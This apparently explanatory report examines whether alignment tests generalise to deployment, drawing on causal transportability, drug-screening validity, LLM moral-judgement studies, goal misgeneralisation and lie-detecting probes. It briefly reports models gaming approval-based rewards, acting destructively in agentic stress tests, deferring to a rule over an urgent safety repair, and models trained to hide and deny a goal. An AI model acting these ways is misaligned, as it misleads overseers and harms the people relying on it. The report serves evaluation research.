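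How much the company needs to check depends on whether the tested assistant is standing in for the panel or for the same assistant at work. Language models share no ancestry with people, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), researchers only partly understand how artificial networks work, so it is unclear what else these networks can represent. This is a serious difficulty if the assistant stands in for the panel, but less of one if it stands in for itself at work, because the tested and working versions have identical weights.

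### Marking where two settings differ

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a method for adjusting a result from one setting to apply to a different one. They call a result transportable if one can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the original one and observations of the new one, given stated assumptions about how the two differ.

Their simplest example is a treatment that researchers have tested in Los Angeles and want to use in New York, where people are older on average. In the diagram, one arrow runs from treatment to outcome. Another runs from age to treatment, because older people seek the treatment more often, and a third runs from age to outcome, because age also affects how they do. A square labelled S stands for whatever makes the two cities different, and its only arrow points to age.

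No arrow runs from S to the outcome. This represents the assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If that is true, the result for New York is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), added up over all ages z

Here P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York, y is the outcome, and do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment instead of letting people choose it. The formula weights the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population. Suppose 40% of treated people under 60 recover, and 10% of treated people who are older. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are under 60, the recovery rate there is 34%. If only half of New Yorkers are under 60, the expected rate in New York is 25%.

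Reweighting can go wrong if researchers use the wrong variable. Suppose they recorded language skills instead of age, and skills vary with age but don't affect recovery. The two cities differ in language skills. If that is only because New Yorkers acquire them younger, the age mix is the same and the Los Angeles figure of 34% needs no adjustment. If it is because New Yorkers are older, the figure needs adjusting. Since nobody recorded age, the data fit both explanations, much as the same data can fit two different mechanisms inside an AI system. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that statistics alone can't settle whether a result can be carried over, because that is a question about causes.

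For the assistant, the diagram could have an arrow from S to the kind of case and another from the kind of case to the assistant's behaviour. Suppose a further test finds serious errors in 1% of routine cases and 20% of conflicts of interest. If conflicts make up 5% of the test but 30% of purchasing, the overall error rate is about 2% in the test and the expected rate in purchasing is 6.7%. This figure is an estimate, whereas the coverage bound is a worst case, but calculating it requires error rates for every kind of case that matters.

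The company could also choose a misleading variable, like language skills in the medical example. Suppose the assistant made most of its errors on long test cases, but those cases were hard because they involved divided loyalties. Reweighting by length would predict few errors in purchasing, where kickback offers may be short and friendly, even though a two-line email can involve divided loyalties just as well.

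The formula fails if there should also be an arrow from S to the assistant's behaviour. A savings target, a payment tool or the absence of any sign of a test might change how the assistant handles the same kind of case. Reweighting the old results cannot then give the right answer, so the company needs evidence from the job or from a close copy of it. If S points to every variable, the two settings have no known mechanism in common, and the company can infer nothing about one from the experiment in the other.

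Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ. One is how common things are, which is the only level reweighting deals with. Another is how strongly one thing affects another. For example, the assistant might give little weight to a character's rank in a story but a lot to an instruction from its own manager. The third is which causes exist at all, as when a savings target influences orders but nothing like it was in the test. To check for differences at the last two levels directly, the company would need to know a lot about how the assistant behaves at work, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

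The method therefore still depends on assumptions, but it has the advantage of making them visible. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to list the ways a result might fail to carry over, because this looks prudent. They avoid stating what would have to be true for it to carry over, because that invites criticism. A company that draws the diagram has to state these assumptions, since each arrow it leaves out is one it must defend.

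### Track record

A good track record can also justify trusting a test when nobody understands why it works, as it did for the forced swim test with the older antidepressants. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolation may not require tracing a process. To rely on a track record, the new system and its job must resemble those in the record closely enough for the old relationship between test results and outcomes to hold.

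Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, measure the predictive validity of a drug screening test as the correlation, across many candidate drugs, between scores on the test and results at a later, more definitive stage, ideally in patients. For an alignment evaluation, it would be the correlation, across many AI systems, between test scores and how well the systems behave in use. This differs from the correlation between one assistant's ratings and a panel's, which is calculated across cases rather than systems.

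Small differences in this correlation matter a lot when a company picks a system because of an exceptional score. Suppose test scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the correlation is r, systems that score s have an average true quality of rs, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Suppose a system scores 3, which puts it in roughly the top 1 in 740, and the job requires a true quality of at least 2.

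| Correlation of score with true quality | Average true quality at a score of 3 | Chance that true quality exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 28% |

The same outstanding score is strong evidence in the top row and weak evidence in the bottom row, because at lower correlations more of an extreme score comes from features that help the system in the test but not in use.

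Testing many more candidates can help only about as much as a modest improvement in the test. With ten times as many systems to choose from, the company could raise its cutoff from 3 to about 3.64. At a correlation of 0.5, this would raise the chance that a system at the cutoff is good enough from 28% to 42%. Improving the test's correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 would do almost as much. Matching an improvement from 0.5 to 0.7 would take a hundred times as many systems. This fits Scannell and Bosley's main finding that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates a laboratory can test.

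Scannell and Bosley suggest that worsening tests might help explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as laboratories became far more efficient. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 follow-up they wrote with colleagues, gives the example of antibiotics. Around 1930, researchers who tried a few hundred compounds in living animals had more success than companies that screened about ten million against isolated bacterial targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Many other things changed between those dates, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tests were responsible, but it shows that screening more compounds wasn't enough on its own.

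Using more test cases for each system makes the scores more consistent, so repeating the test gives nearly the same ranking, but it doesn't raise predictive validity. If the test rewards polite language and the job requires honesty about money, a longer test will only measure politeness more precisely.

The figures in the table assume a bell curve, which may describe AI systems badly. If most systems behave well and a few behave disastrously, the average correlation could look good even though the test misses the disastrous ones. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, though not always, got similar results. The figures also assume that developers didn't adjust the system to do well on the test. If they did, its score may rise without any change in how it behaves in use, and the old correlation no longer applies. A new training method could have the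 same effect if it changes which habits lead to a high score.

A correlation also holds only within some domain. Scannell and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which predicts the motion of everyday objects very well but fails for atoms and for objects moving near the speed of light. For decades, researchers screened cancer drugs on fast-growing cells that resembled only a few human cancers. The drugs they found cured some childhood leukaemias and testicular cancers but did little for most patients with advanced cancer. The screening tests were good at finding drugs for faster-growing cancers. Some blood cancers double in size within one to four days, whereas some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. Similarly, an alignment evaluation with a good record on chatbots that answer questions might be a poor guide to agents that spend money.

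Drug companies rarely know the correlation for their own tests, because most of the candidates they reject never reach patients. They would also need hundreds of candidates to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. Scannell and colleagues recommend giving an estimate with a range, such as 0.7 with a plausible range of 0.4 to 0.8, instead of rating a test "four out of five". Until someone has measured how well an alignment evaluation predicts a system's behaviour in use, the company would have to guess in this way. With a range that wide, the chance that a system scoring 3 is good enough could be anywhere from about 19% to 75%.

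### Agreement on the hard cases

Even a high correlation within the tested range can shrink when the cases become more alike. Suppose people and the assistant rate how wrong 3,000 acts are, from taking the last biscuit to large-scale fraud, and their ratings correlate at 0.95. The company cares mostly about close calls, where people's ratings are bunched together. Under the same bell-curve model, the correlation among a narrower set of cases is:

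r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the original correlation, and u is the standard deviation of people's ratings in the narrower set divided by their standard deviation in the full set. If the standard deviation for the hard cases is 30% of that for the full set, u is 0.3, and the correlation falls from 0.95 to about 0.67.

The assistant is no less accurate than before. Its ratings scatter around the overall trend with a standard deviation of about 0.31, on a scale where the full set of ratings has a standard deviation of 1. That scatter is small compared with the difference between a stolen biscuit and a fraud. But the hard cases differ from one another by only about 0.3 in people's ratings, so the scatter is as large as the differences the assistant has to detect.

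The formula assumes that the two sets of ratings have a straight-line relationship, that the scatter is the same for easy and hard cases, and that the company picked the hard cases by people's ratings alone. If the assistant is less consistent on hard cases, the correlation will fall below 0.67. The formula also fails if the assistant rates the same act differently at work. It also works in reverse, so a developer could raise a mediocre correlation by adding cases of murder and kindness that everyone agrees on.

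The same arithmetic can make a useful test look bad. Companies mostly deploy systems that scored well, and those scores are close together. Suppose an alignment evaluation correlates at 0.6 with conduct in use across all systems, but the deployed systems' scores have only 30% of the original spread. Among the deployed systems, the correlation would be about 0.22. A company that looked only at those systems might decide that the evaluation was nearly useless and drop it.

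## Does agreement with human moral judgement survive new cases?

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, to rate 464 scenarios from earlier psychology studies. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95, and the match held across ages and genders. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers took this as a sign that AI systems could replace human participants in some studies.

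A correlation this high can hide large differences. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlation was high again, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine scores, so it often gave the same score to acts that people saw as very different. Exaggeration does little harm if the company only needs its purchasing assistant to recognise which acts are wrong, but it matters more if the assistant has to choose between querying an invoice and reporting the supplier to the police.

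Dillion's scenarios also came from published studies. GPT-3.5's training data may have included them, or people's opinions about very similar acts, so the 0.95 correlation is weak evidence of agreement on new cases.

### Small changes in wording

Schröder and colleagues tested this by changing a few words in each of 30 of Dillion's scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, a man who "cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" now did it "to shave him". Someone who had campaigned to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" now campaigned for "rightfully convicted" ones. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four AI systems rated both sets. One of them, CENTAUR, is Llama 3.1 trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

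People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about −3.9. For the prisoners, people's average fell from 2.6 to −1.4, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 3.8. Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings changed by 2.2 points on average, much more than any AI system's did.

| AI system | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in the system's rating |
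|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | about 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Even the remaining correlation of 0.53 overstates how well GPT-4o-mini handled the rewording. Its ratings of the original scenarios had a correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, so it would have done about as well by ignoring the changes.

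The original scenarios were also very easy. People's average rating of each was either above 2.3 or below −1.9. A system that gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would have reached a correlation of about 0.99 on these 30 scenarios without distinguishing a kind act from a heroic one.

One objection is that some of the rewordings are bizarre. In one, somebody closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and in another, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. People also disagreed more about the new versions. The standard deviation of their ratings was about 2.2 on average, compared with 1.6 for the originals. An AI system that treats a strange word as a typing error might be doing what most users want.

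This objection explains only part of the result. The instructions told both people and AI systems that odd wording was not a mistake. Nearly 190 people rated each version, so the human averages are still accurate to within about 0.3 points. Those averages were closer together than before, which by itself lowers a correlation, but the range-restriction formula shows that this would reduce 0.99 only to about 0.95. Some of the rewordings are also ordinary. People rated setting traps for stray cats as wrong and setting them for rats as acceptable, while GPT-4o-mini rated both as wrong.

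In purchasing, small differences in wording often decide whether something is allowed. Paying an invoice after the goods arrive is routine, but paying it before then may enable fraud.

### Evidence from newer systems

These four systems are old, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on systems from 2026. A repeat would not cost much. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), a comparison of five frontier models, put the price of its 3,000 queries at about $30. But a repeat would need new scenarios, since newer systems may have trained on the published ones. Newer systems don't always agree with people more than older ones do. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which compares preferences about whom a driverless car should spare, a GPT-4 version from January 2024 matched people's preferences more closely than most of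 the later GPT-4o and o1 models did.

The nearest recent test of whether AI systems change their answers when they should is *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026), which concerns money. Six systems advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. At that price, GPT-4o mini recommended voting yes 87% of the time, while two newer systems, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, almost never did.

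The newer pair also passed every other test that Alexander and Kling could score. For instance, their answers never put a lower value on cleaning up a whole region than on cleaning up one part of it. This suggests that newer systems' answers depend more on what a question means, so Schröder's result may not hold for them. But the values implied by their answers were about four and six times as high as people's.

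Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared AI systems with people more directly. They gave 22 systems dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They then changed the context by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims the reader's own family. Nearly all the systems became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size. However, people shifted most when the victims were family and least when the benefits were spelled out, whereas most of the systems shifted most when the benefits were spelled out.

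Sauter and Schirmer also found that models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not always shift as people did when the dilemmas were changed. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, and its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, but its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 and 0.61 for two of the three changes.

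These correlations are rough because the survey was small. If the 132 people were split evenly among the four versions of each dilemma, about 33 judged each version. The random error in the human shift on a single dilemma could then be around 12 percentage points, as large as the average shift. Even a system that responded exactly as people do would get a mediocre correlation with such noisy data. The difference in which changes matter most is probably more reliable, because it averages over all the dilemmas.

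Other studies find that systems change their verdicts when nothing morally relevant has changed. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) describes an experiment in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested systems by putting an unrelated passage before each scenario. Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that such passages could shift judgements by more than 30%, even where the right answer was fairly clear.

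More capable systems may give more stable moral verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding emotion to a scenario could reverse up to 20% of verdicts, but the effect was smaller in the more capable of the seven models tested. Emotion also affects people's judgements, so a system that never changed its verdict would not necessarily agree with them more.

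Agreement has also survived some new cases. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from the finding that people blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same accident. GPT-4 did the same in scenarios from earlier studies, but GPT-3.5 did not. The researchers then wrote a new crash scenario that was unlikely to be in the training data, and people and both models judged the machine more harshly than the human driver. The company might not welcome this agreement, because the assistant could have copied a prejudice. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the harsher view is justified, and suggest that people and models may arrive at it in different ways.

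New cases are often new combinations of familiar facts, and the evidence on those is mixed. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten frontier models rated single acts, then rated people who had done two of them. Adding up the single-act ratings explained 73% of the variation in the pair ratings, with some extra weight on the more extreme act. So a system's verdict on a new combination is fairly predictable from its verdicts on the separate acts, whether or not people would agree with it.

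Matching human judgement is harder when the effect of one fact depends on another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large replication effort in which GPT-4 reproduced 73–81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments but only 46–63% of the interactions. If people blamed a buyer more for accepting a bigger gift, that would be a main effect. If the size of the gift mattered mainly when the buyer was about to choose a supplier, that would be an interaction. A purchasing assistant needs to get interactions right, but a test made up of simple cases would seldom include them.

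### The same verdict for different reasons

An AI system that reaches the same verdicts as people, but for different reasons, may disagree with them when those reasons support different verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts on 500 short moral cases from people and seven AI systems, and compared their reasons on three of the five types of case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority of the human judges on 88–89% of the cases (kappa of about 0.85).

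In one case, a driver is asked about paying at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the systems rejected this excuse. Two of the people marked it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has nothing to do with whether one owes the toll, but every system marked it as morally wrong. Across all the cases about excuses, people's most common reason was irrelevance (38%), while the three frontier systems chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

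This difference could matter in purchasing. Suppose a supplier asks the assistant to waive a safety certificate because the supplier's founder is seriously ill. Someone who considers whether the illness is relevant to the requirement will refuse. A system that responds to how good or bad the situation sounds might agree, because being ill doesn't sound immoral.

People also appealed to promise-keeping much more than the systems did. In the cases about excuses, people chose it more often than any other principle, at 27%. A lot of purchasing involves keeping promises, such as paying on time or honouring an agreed price when a cheaper offer comes along. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked moral violations roughly as people did, but on average judged disloyalty less severely. This could also matter in purchasing, because a buyer who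 secretly owns shares in a supplier is being disloyal to an employer, even if the price is fair.

However, the people in Machidon's study often disagreed with one another about reasons. The study took all the principles that either of two judges chose and measured the share that both chose. In the cases about excuses, this overlap was 27% between two people and 24% between a person and a system. For everyday wrongs, it was 42% and 35%. A system matched a person's reasons almost as well as another person did. The systems' tendency to lean in the same direction over many cases is stronger evidence, although the human side of the comparison rests on only five people from Central Europe.

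*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used larger human samples but only one story. A physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the physician's character and motives, and five AI systems did the same. The first group had read the story as something that happened in their own team, and the systems' character ratings correlated with theirs at 0.90 to 0.95.

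Those correlations rest on four points, the average ratings for silence and for the three ways of reporting. With four points, even a correlation of 0.94 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A high correlation can also miss something important, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a correlation of 0.92 yet gave a physician who stayed silent almost exactly the same character rating as one who went to the newspaper.

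People and the systems differed more clearly in their ratings of motives. On a six-point scale, people rated a physician who reported the fraud as no more motivated to help others than one who stayed silent. All five systems rated the physician who reported it higher on this motive, by 0.65 to 3.5 points. People also rated the physician who reported it as more hostile towards colleagues, by 0.66 points, while the systems' hostility ratings changed little or moved in different directions. When people suspected hostility, they thought less of the physician's character, but this link was weaker in four of the five systems.

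A purchasing assistant with this tendency could be too trusting. When a supplier reports a competitor for bribery, most buyers would consider both that it may be acting from conscience and that it may want the competitor's contract. An assistant that considers only the first motive would agree with buyers that bribery should be reported, but it would be easier to manipulate with false reports.

These studies compare stated reasons, but neither the systems nor the people necessarily used those reasons to reach their verdicts. A system may produce a plausible justification after the fact, and evidence from its internal workings might help to settle whether it did.

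Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about what AI systems understand. They re-examined MoReBench, a test in which philosophers list the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, frontier systems covered only 68–72% of the philosophers' points when they wrote an ordinary answer. Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison is unfair, because an ordinary answer doesn't have to mention everything its author knows. When they asked the systems to list points, as the philosophers had, the systems covered 84–89%. The systems' lists also included many relevant points that the philosophers' lists lacked.

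This is good evidence that systems can recognise what matters in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they weigh those things well, since a long list can include the right points without giving them the right importance. The test also barely separates strong systems from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer, and the small models did much worse at the latter.

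### Training for approval

Developers train AI systems to win people's approval, which makes agreement harder to interpret. Machidon and colleagues trace this training method to 2017, when Christiano and others used people's choices between pairs of outputs instead of a hand-written definition of success. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had used it to produce small language models whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models without this training.

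The method usually has three steps. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the main system so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model, which can score far more answers than people can.

The reward model stands in for human judges, and it makes mistakes. Suppose people find an answer 0.2 points worse for every unnecessary ethical warning it contains, but the reward model has learned to add 0.1 points for each warning because good answers often include them. Ten unnecessary warnings then raise an answer's reward by one point while making it two points worse to people. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, so the system will tend to learn to exploit such mistakes. Early on, it may mostly improve in ways that people like too. Once those improvements run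 out, further training can raise the reward while making the answers worse, which is called reward-model over-optimisation.

A better reward model would reduce this problem, but it can't correct mistakes made by the people it learns from. Suppose the purchasing assistant writes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and hurried reviewers approve 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the 820 they approve, 60 (7%) are wrong. Now suppose training for approval makes the assistant more persuasive but no more accurate, so reviewers still approve 95% of the right recommendations but now approve 70% of the wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 82% to 90%, which the company would see as an improvement. But it would be paying for 140 mistakes instead of 60, and 16% of the approved recommendations would be wrong.

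People's reactions to moral advice from AI systems suggest that this worry is realistic. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. Schröder and colleagues report that the participants found GPT-4's evaluations more rational, trustworthy and intelligent. The human evaluations came from university undergraduates, so they set a fairly low standard for comparison. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the way GPT-4 writes. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above an expert ethicist's, which is harder to dismiss but still measures approval.

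People can prefer an AI system's moral justifications even when its verdicts differ from human ones. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that the verdicts of two GPT-3.5 models differed from people's, especially when a dilemma required the reader to harm someone personally. In those same dilemmas, such as pushing a person off a bridge to save five others, 230 new participants preferred the models' justifications to the human ones. They also tended to disagree with any answer they believed a machine had written, so they were not simply deferring to AI. *A moral Turing test*, the journal version, reports that signs of formal reasoning and of weighing costs against benefits were among the features of a text that influenced agreement. An AI system can learn to produce those features whether or not its conclusion is right.

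An essay in the Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter argues that training for approval also undermines moral tests. A system that recognises a moral dilemma as a test can infer which answer the grader probably wants, whereas recognising a physics problem as a test doesn't help solve it. In one of the essay's examples, a traveller asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit an elephant sanctuary. Nearly everyone who compares the two online is an animal advocate, so a system can give the approved answer by continuing a familiar pattern, without caring about elephants or even suspecting a test.

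The essay offers little data of its own for this. Across six systems, those that scored higher on an animal-welfare test also tended to do better at logic puzzles that depend on guessing what the puzzle-maker had in mind. But newer systems tend to be better at most things, so the two scores could rise together even if they are unrelated. The argument about elephants is stronger, because it applies to any test whose questions appear mainly in discussions that favour one answer.

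Training for approval may also make a system behave better. Someone who learns honesty by being praised for it can still become honest. But after such training, we should expect a high agreement score whether the system has learned good judgement or what reviewers like, so the score does little to distinguish the two. The company would learn more from a measure that the training didn't target. It could have an auditor spend a day checking each of 50 recommendations against delivery records, and compare the results with the reviewers' quick approvals.

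### From saying to doing

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that most research on this subject compares systems' stated judgements with people's. A few studies instead compare a system's judgements with its own actions. Reblitz-Richardson describes a 2025 study in which Strakhov and Claude gave nine models the same dilemmas in two forms. The models judged what was right for someone else to do in one form, and could act by using software tools in the other. The action differed from the judgement in 47.6% of 351 pairs.

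Some of these reversals must be random, because the study used only one answer for each form of a dilemma. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that their four models contradicted themselves on 4–13% of Reddit dilemmas when asked the same question again. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain reversals in nearly half of the pairs, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and dilemmas. The reversals were not all for the worse, since the models more often became cautious when they had to act (48.5% of reversals) than bold (36.5%).

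Reblitz-Richardson's own measure is stricter, because it uses the majority choice over 32 attempts and counts only changes for the worse. But the two questions differed in format as well as perspective, since the models could reason at length before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. Some of the gap may therefore be a difference between considered answers and hasty ones. This could explain why OLMo-3, one of the two models with a gap, sometimes acted against its judgement even without pressure. It doesn't explain why OLMo-3 did so more often under pressure, because the format was the same in both conditions.

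When the two models with a gap reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their own judgements. This is encouraging for a purchasing assistant, which has time to think before it places an order, but the reasoning seems to have made the models follow written rules more closely, whether or not that was best. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which waiting for a required approval would harm someone who wasn't present. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards obeying the rule in these scenarios, and did the same for GPT-OSS-20B, which had shown no gap. It had only about a seventh of its usual effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which tended to contact the approver instead. A purchasing assistant that behaved like OLMo-3 might refuse to replace a faulty safety valve until a manager returned from holiday.

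A model can describe moral considerations well and still fail to act on its judgement. Llama 3.1 8B covered most of the philosophers' points in Zhu and Lazar's study, but the version Meta trained to follow instructions was one of the two that acted against their own judgement. Shao and colleagues found in 2024 that models answered questions about privacy better than they protected it when acting as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes stress tests in imaginary companies where models with good scores on moral judgement acted destructively once their goals conflicted. These stress tests show what can happen under pressure the researchers designed, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

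Economists have a similar problem with surveys that ask people what they would pay for cleaner water, because people can say yes without having to pay. Where they can, economists check the answers against real payments. Alexander and Kling could not do this with their AI advisers, which never pay for anything. The company can make the comparison because its purchasing assistant spends money. It could ask the assistant whether a buyer may split an order to avoid needing a manager's approval, then enter an order just above the approval limit into a copy of the company's purchasing system. Repeating the question and the order many times, with and without a savings target, would show how often the assistant does what it has said is wrong.

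## Can looking inside an AI system show why it agrees?

In the moral test, the purchasing assistant may have condemned kickbacks because they cheat an employer, or because stories about kickbacks tend to contain words like "secretly". Its verdicts could be the same either way, but if it relied on such words, it could miss a kickback at work that a supplier offered openly and called a loyalty bonus.

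### Equal scores from different causes

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the character could reach, without retraining the agent or changing the rules. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

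Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so no one could tell from the agent's score which of them it had learned.

Even the score on the new levels can overstate an agent's success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because a character running to the right hits many coins by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

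More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. An agent trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variation, and kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training. In each case the researchers knew which feature to vary, whereas the company would first have to suspect that its assistant relies on words like "secretly".

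D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, kept even more the same. They trained 50 image-recognition systems with the same design, photographs and procedure, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details of training such as the network's starting weights. On new photographs from the same source, the systems named the object correctly 75.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points between systems. On heavily pixelated copies, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. With 50 systems, that would typically put the best and the worst about ten points apart. A system's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

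The same thing happened with ten systems meant to detect diabetic eye disease in clinics. The systems were identical except for their random starting weights in the last stage of training. They differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Many solutions fit the training data and the test equally well, and training picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. They found signs of it in every application they examined, including language and medical records. Santos-Grueiro proved that systems with identical test results can differ elsewhere, but not that this happens in practice. In these experiments, ordinary training produced systems with nearly identical scores that did differ elsewhere.

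Underspecification and flawed data need different remedies. One system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Using the ink improved its score, so any system trained to do as well as possible on those images would learn to use it, whatever the random seed. Fixing this requires different data. With underspecification, a better system that scores equally well may already exist, and the developer needs a further test to find it.

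CoinRun is underspecified too, but the agents made the same wrong choice with every seed the researchers tried, probably because "go right" is easier to learn. So if the company trained ten assistants and they all behaved alike in a trial, they might still share a shortcut.

### What evidence of a shared cause would look like

To establish construct validity by looking inside a system, researchers would have to find internal activity that tracks the relevant consideration, such as whether an offer cheats the employer. They would then have to show that changing this activity changes the decision, and that the activity plays the same role when the assistant has a budget.

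Finding the activity is not enough to predict what a system will do, as an agent trained on the video game CoinRun shows. One part of its network chose the moves and another estimated how much reward was coming. Langosco and colleagues examined the estimates on 950 images and found that they were high near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. The estimates peaked just before the end wall, which suggests that the agent was aiming for the wall and would stop there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

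### Reading internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a system's activations as its input. Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built probes that detect when a system says something it internally represents as false:

1. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which ended in a falsehood that the conversation itself exposed. For instance, an assistant might misreport the result of a tool it had just used.
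2. They ran the conversations through the system and recorded its activations at six depths in the network, over the last question and answer.
3. They trained the probe to distinguish the false endings from the true ones.
4. To check a new reply, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the answer, first as "Yes" and then as "No". The difference between the probe's two scores was the measurement.

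They then tried the probes on eight systems that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One steered business customers towards renting computers from a fictional firm, Bird Labs. Such denials are a good test because the same sentence can be a lie from one system and true from another. The researchers also removed the systems' written reasoning, so the text didn't reveal which denials were lies. If the probes can still separate the false denials from the true ones, the difference can't come from the wording, and the activations must contain information about the goal.

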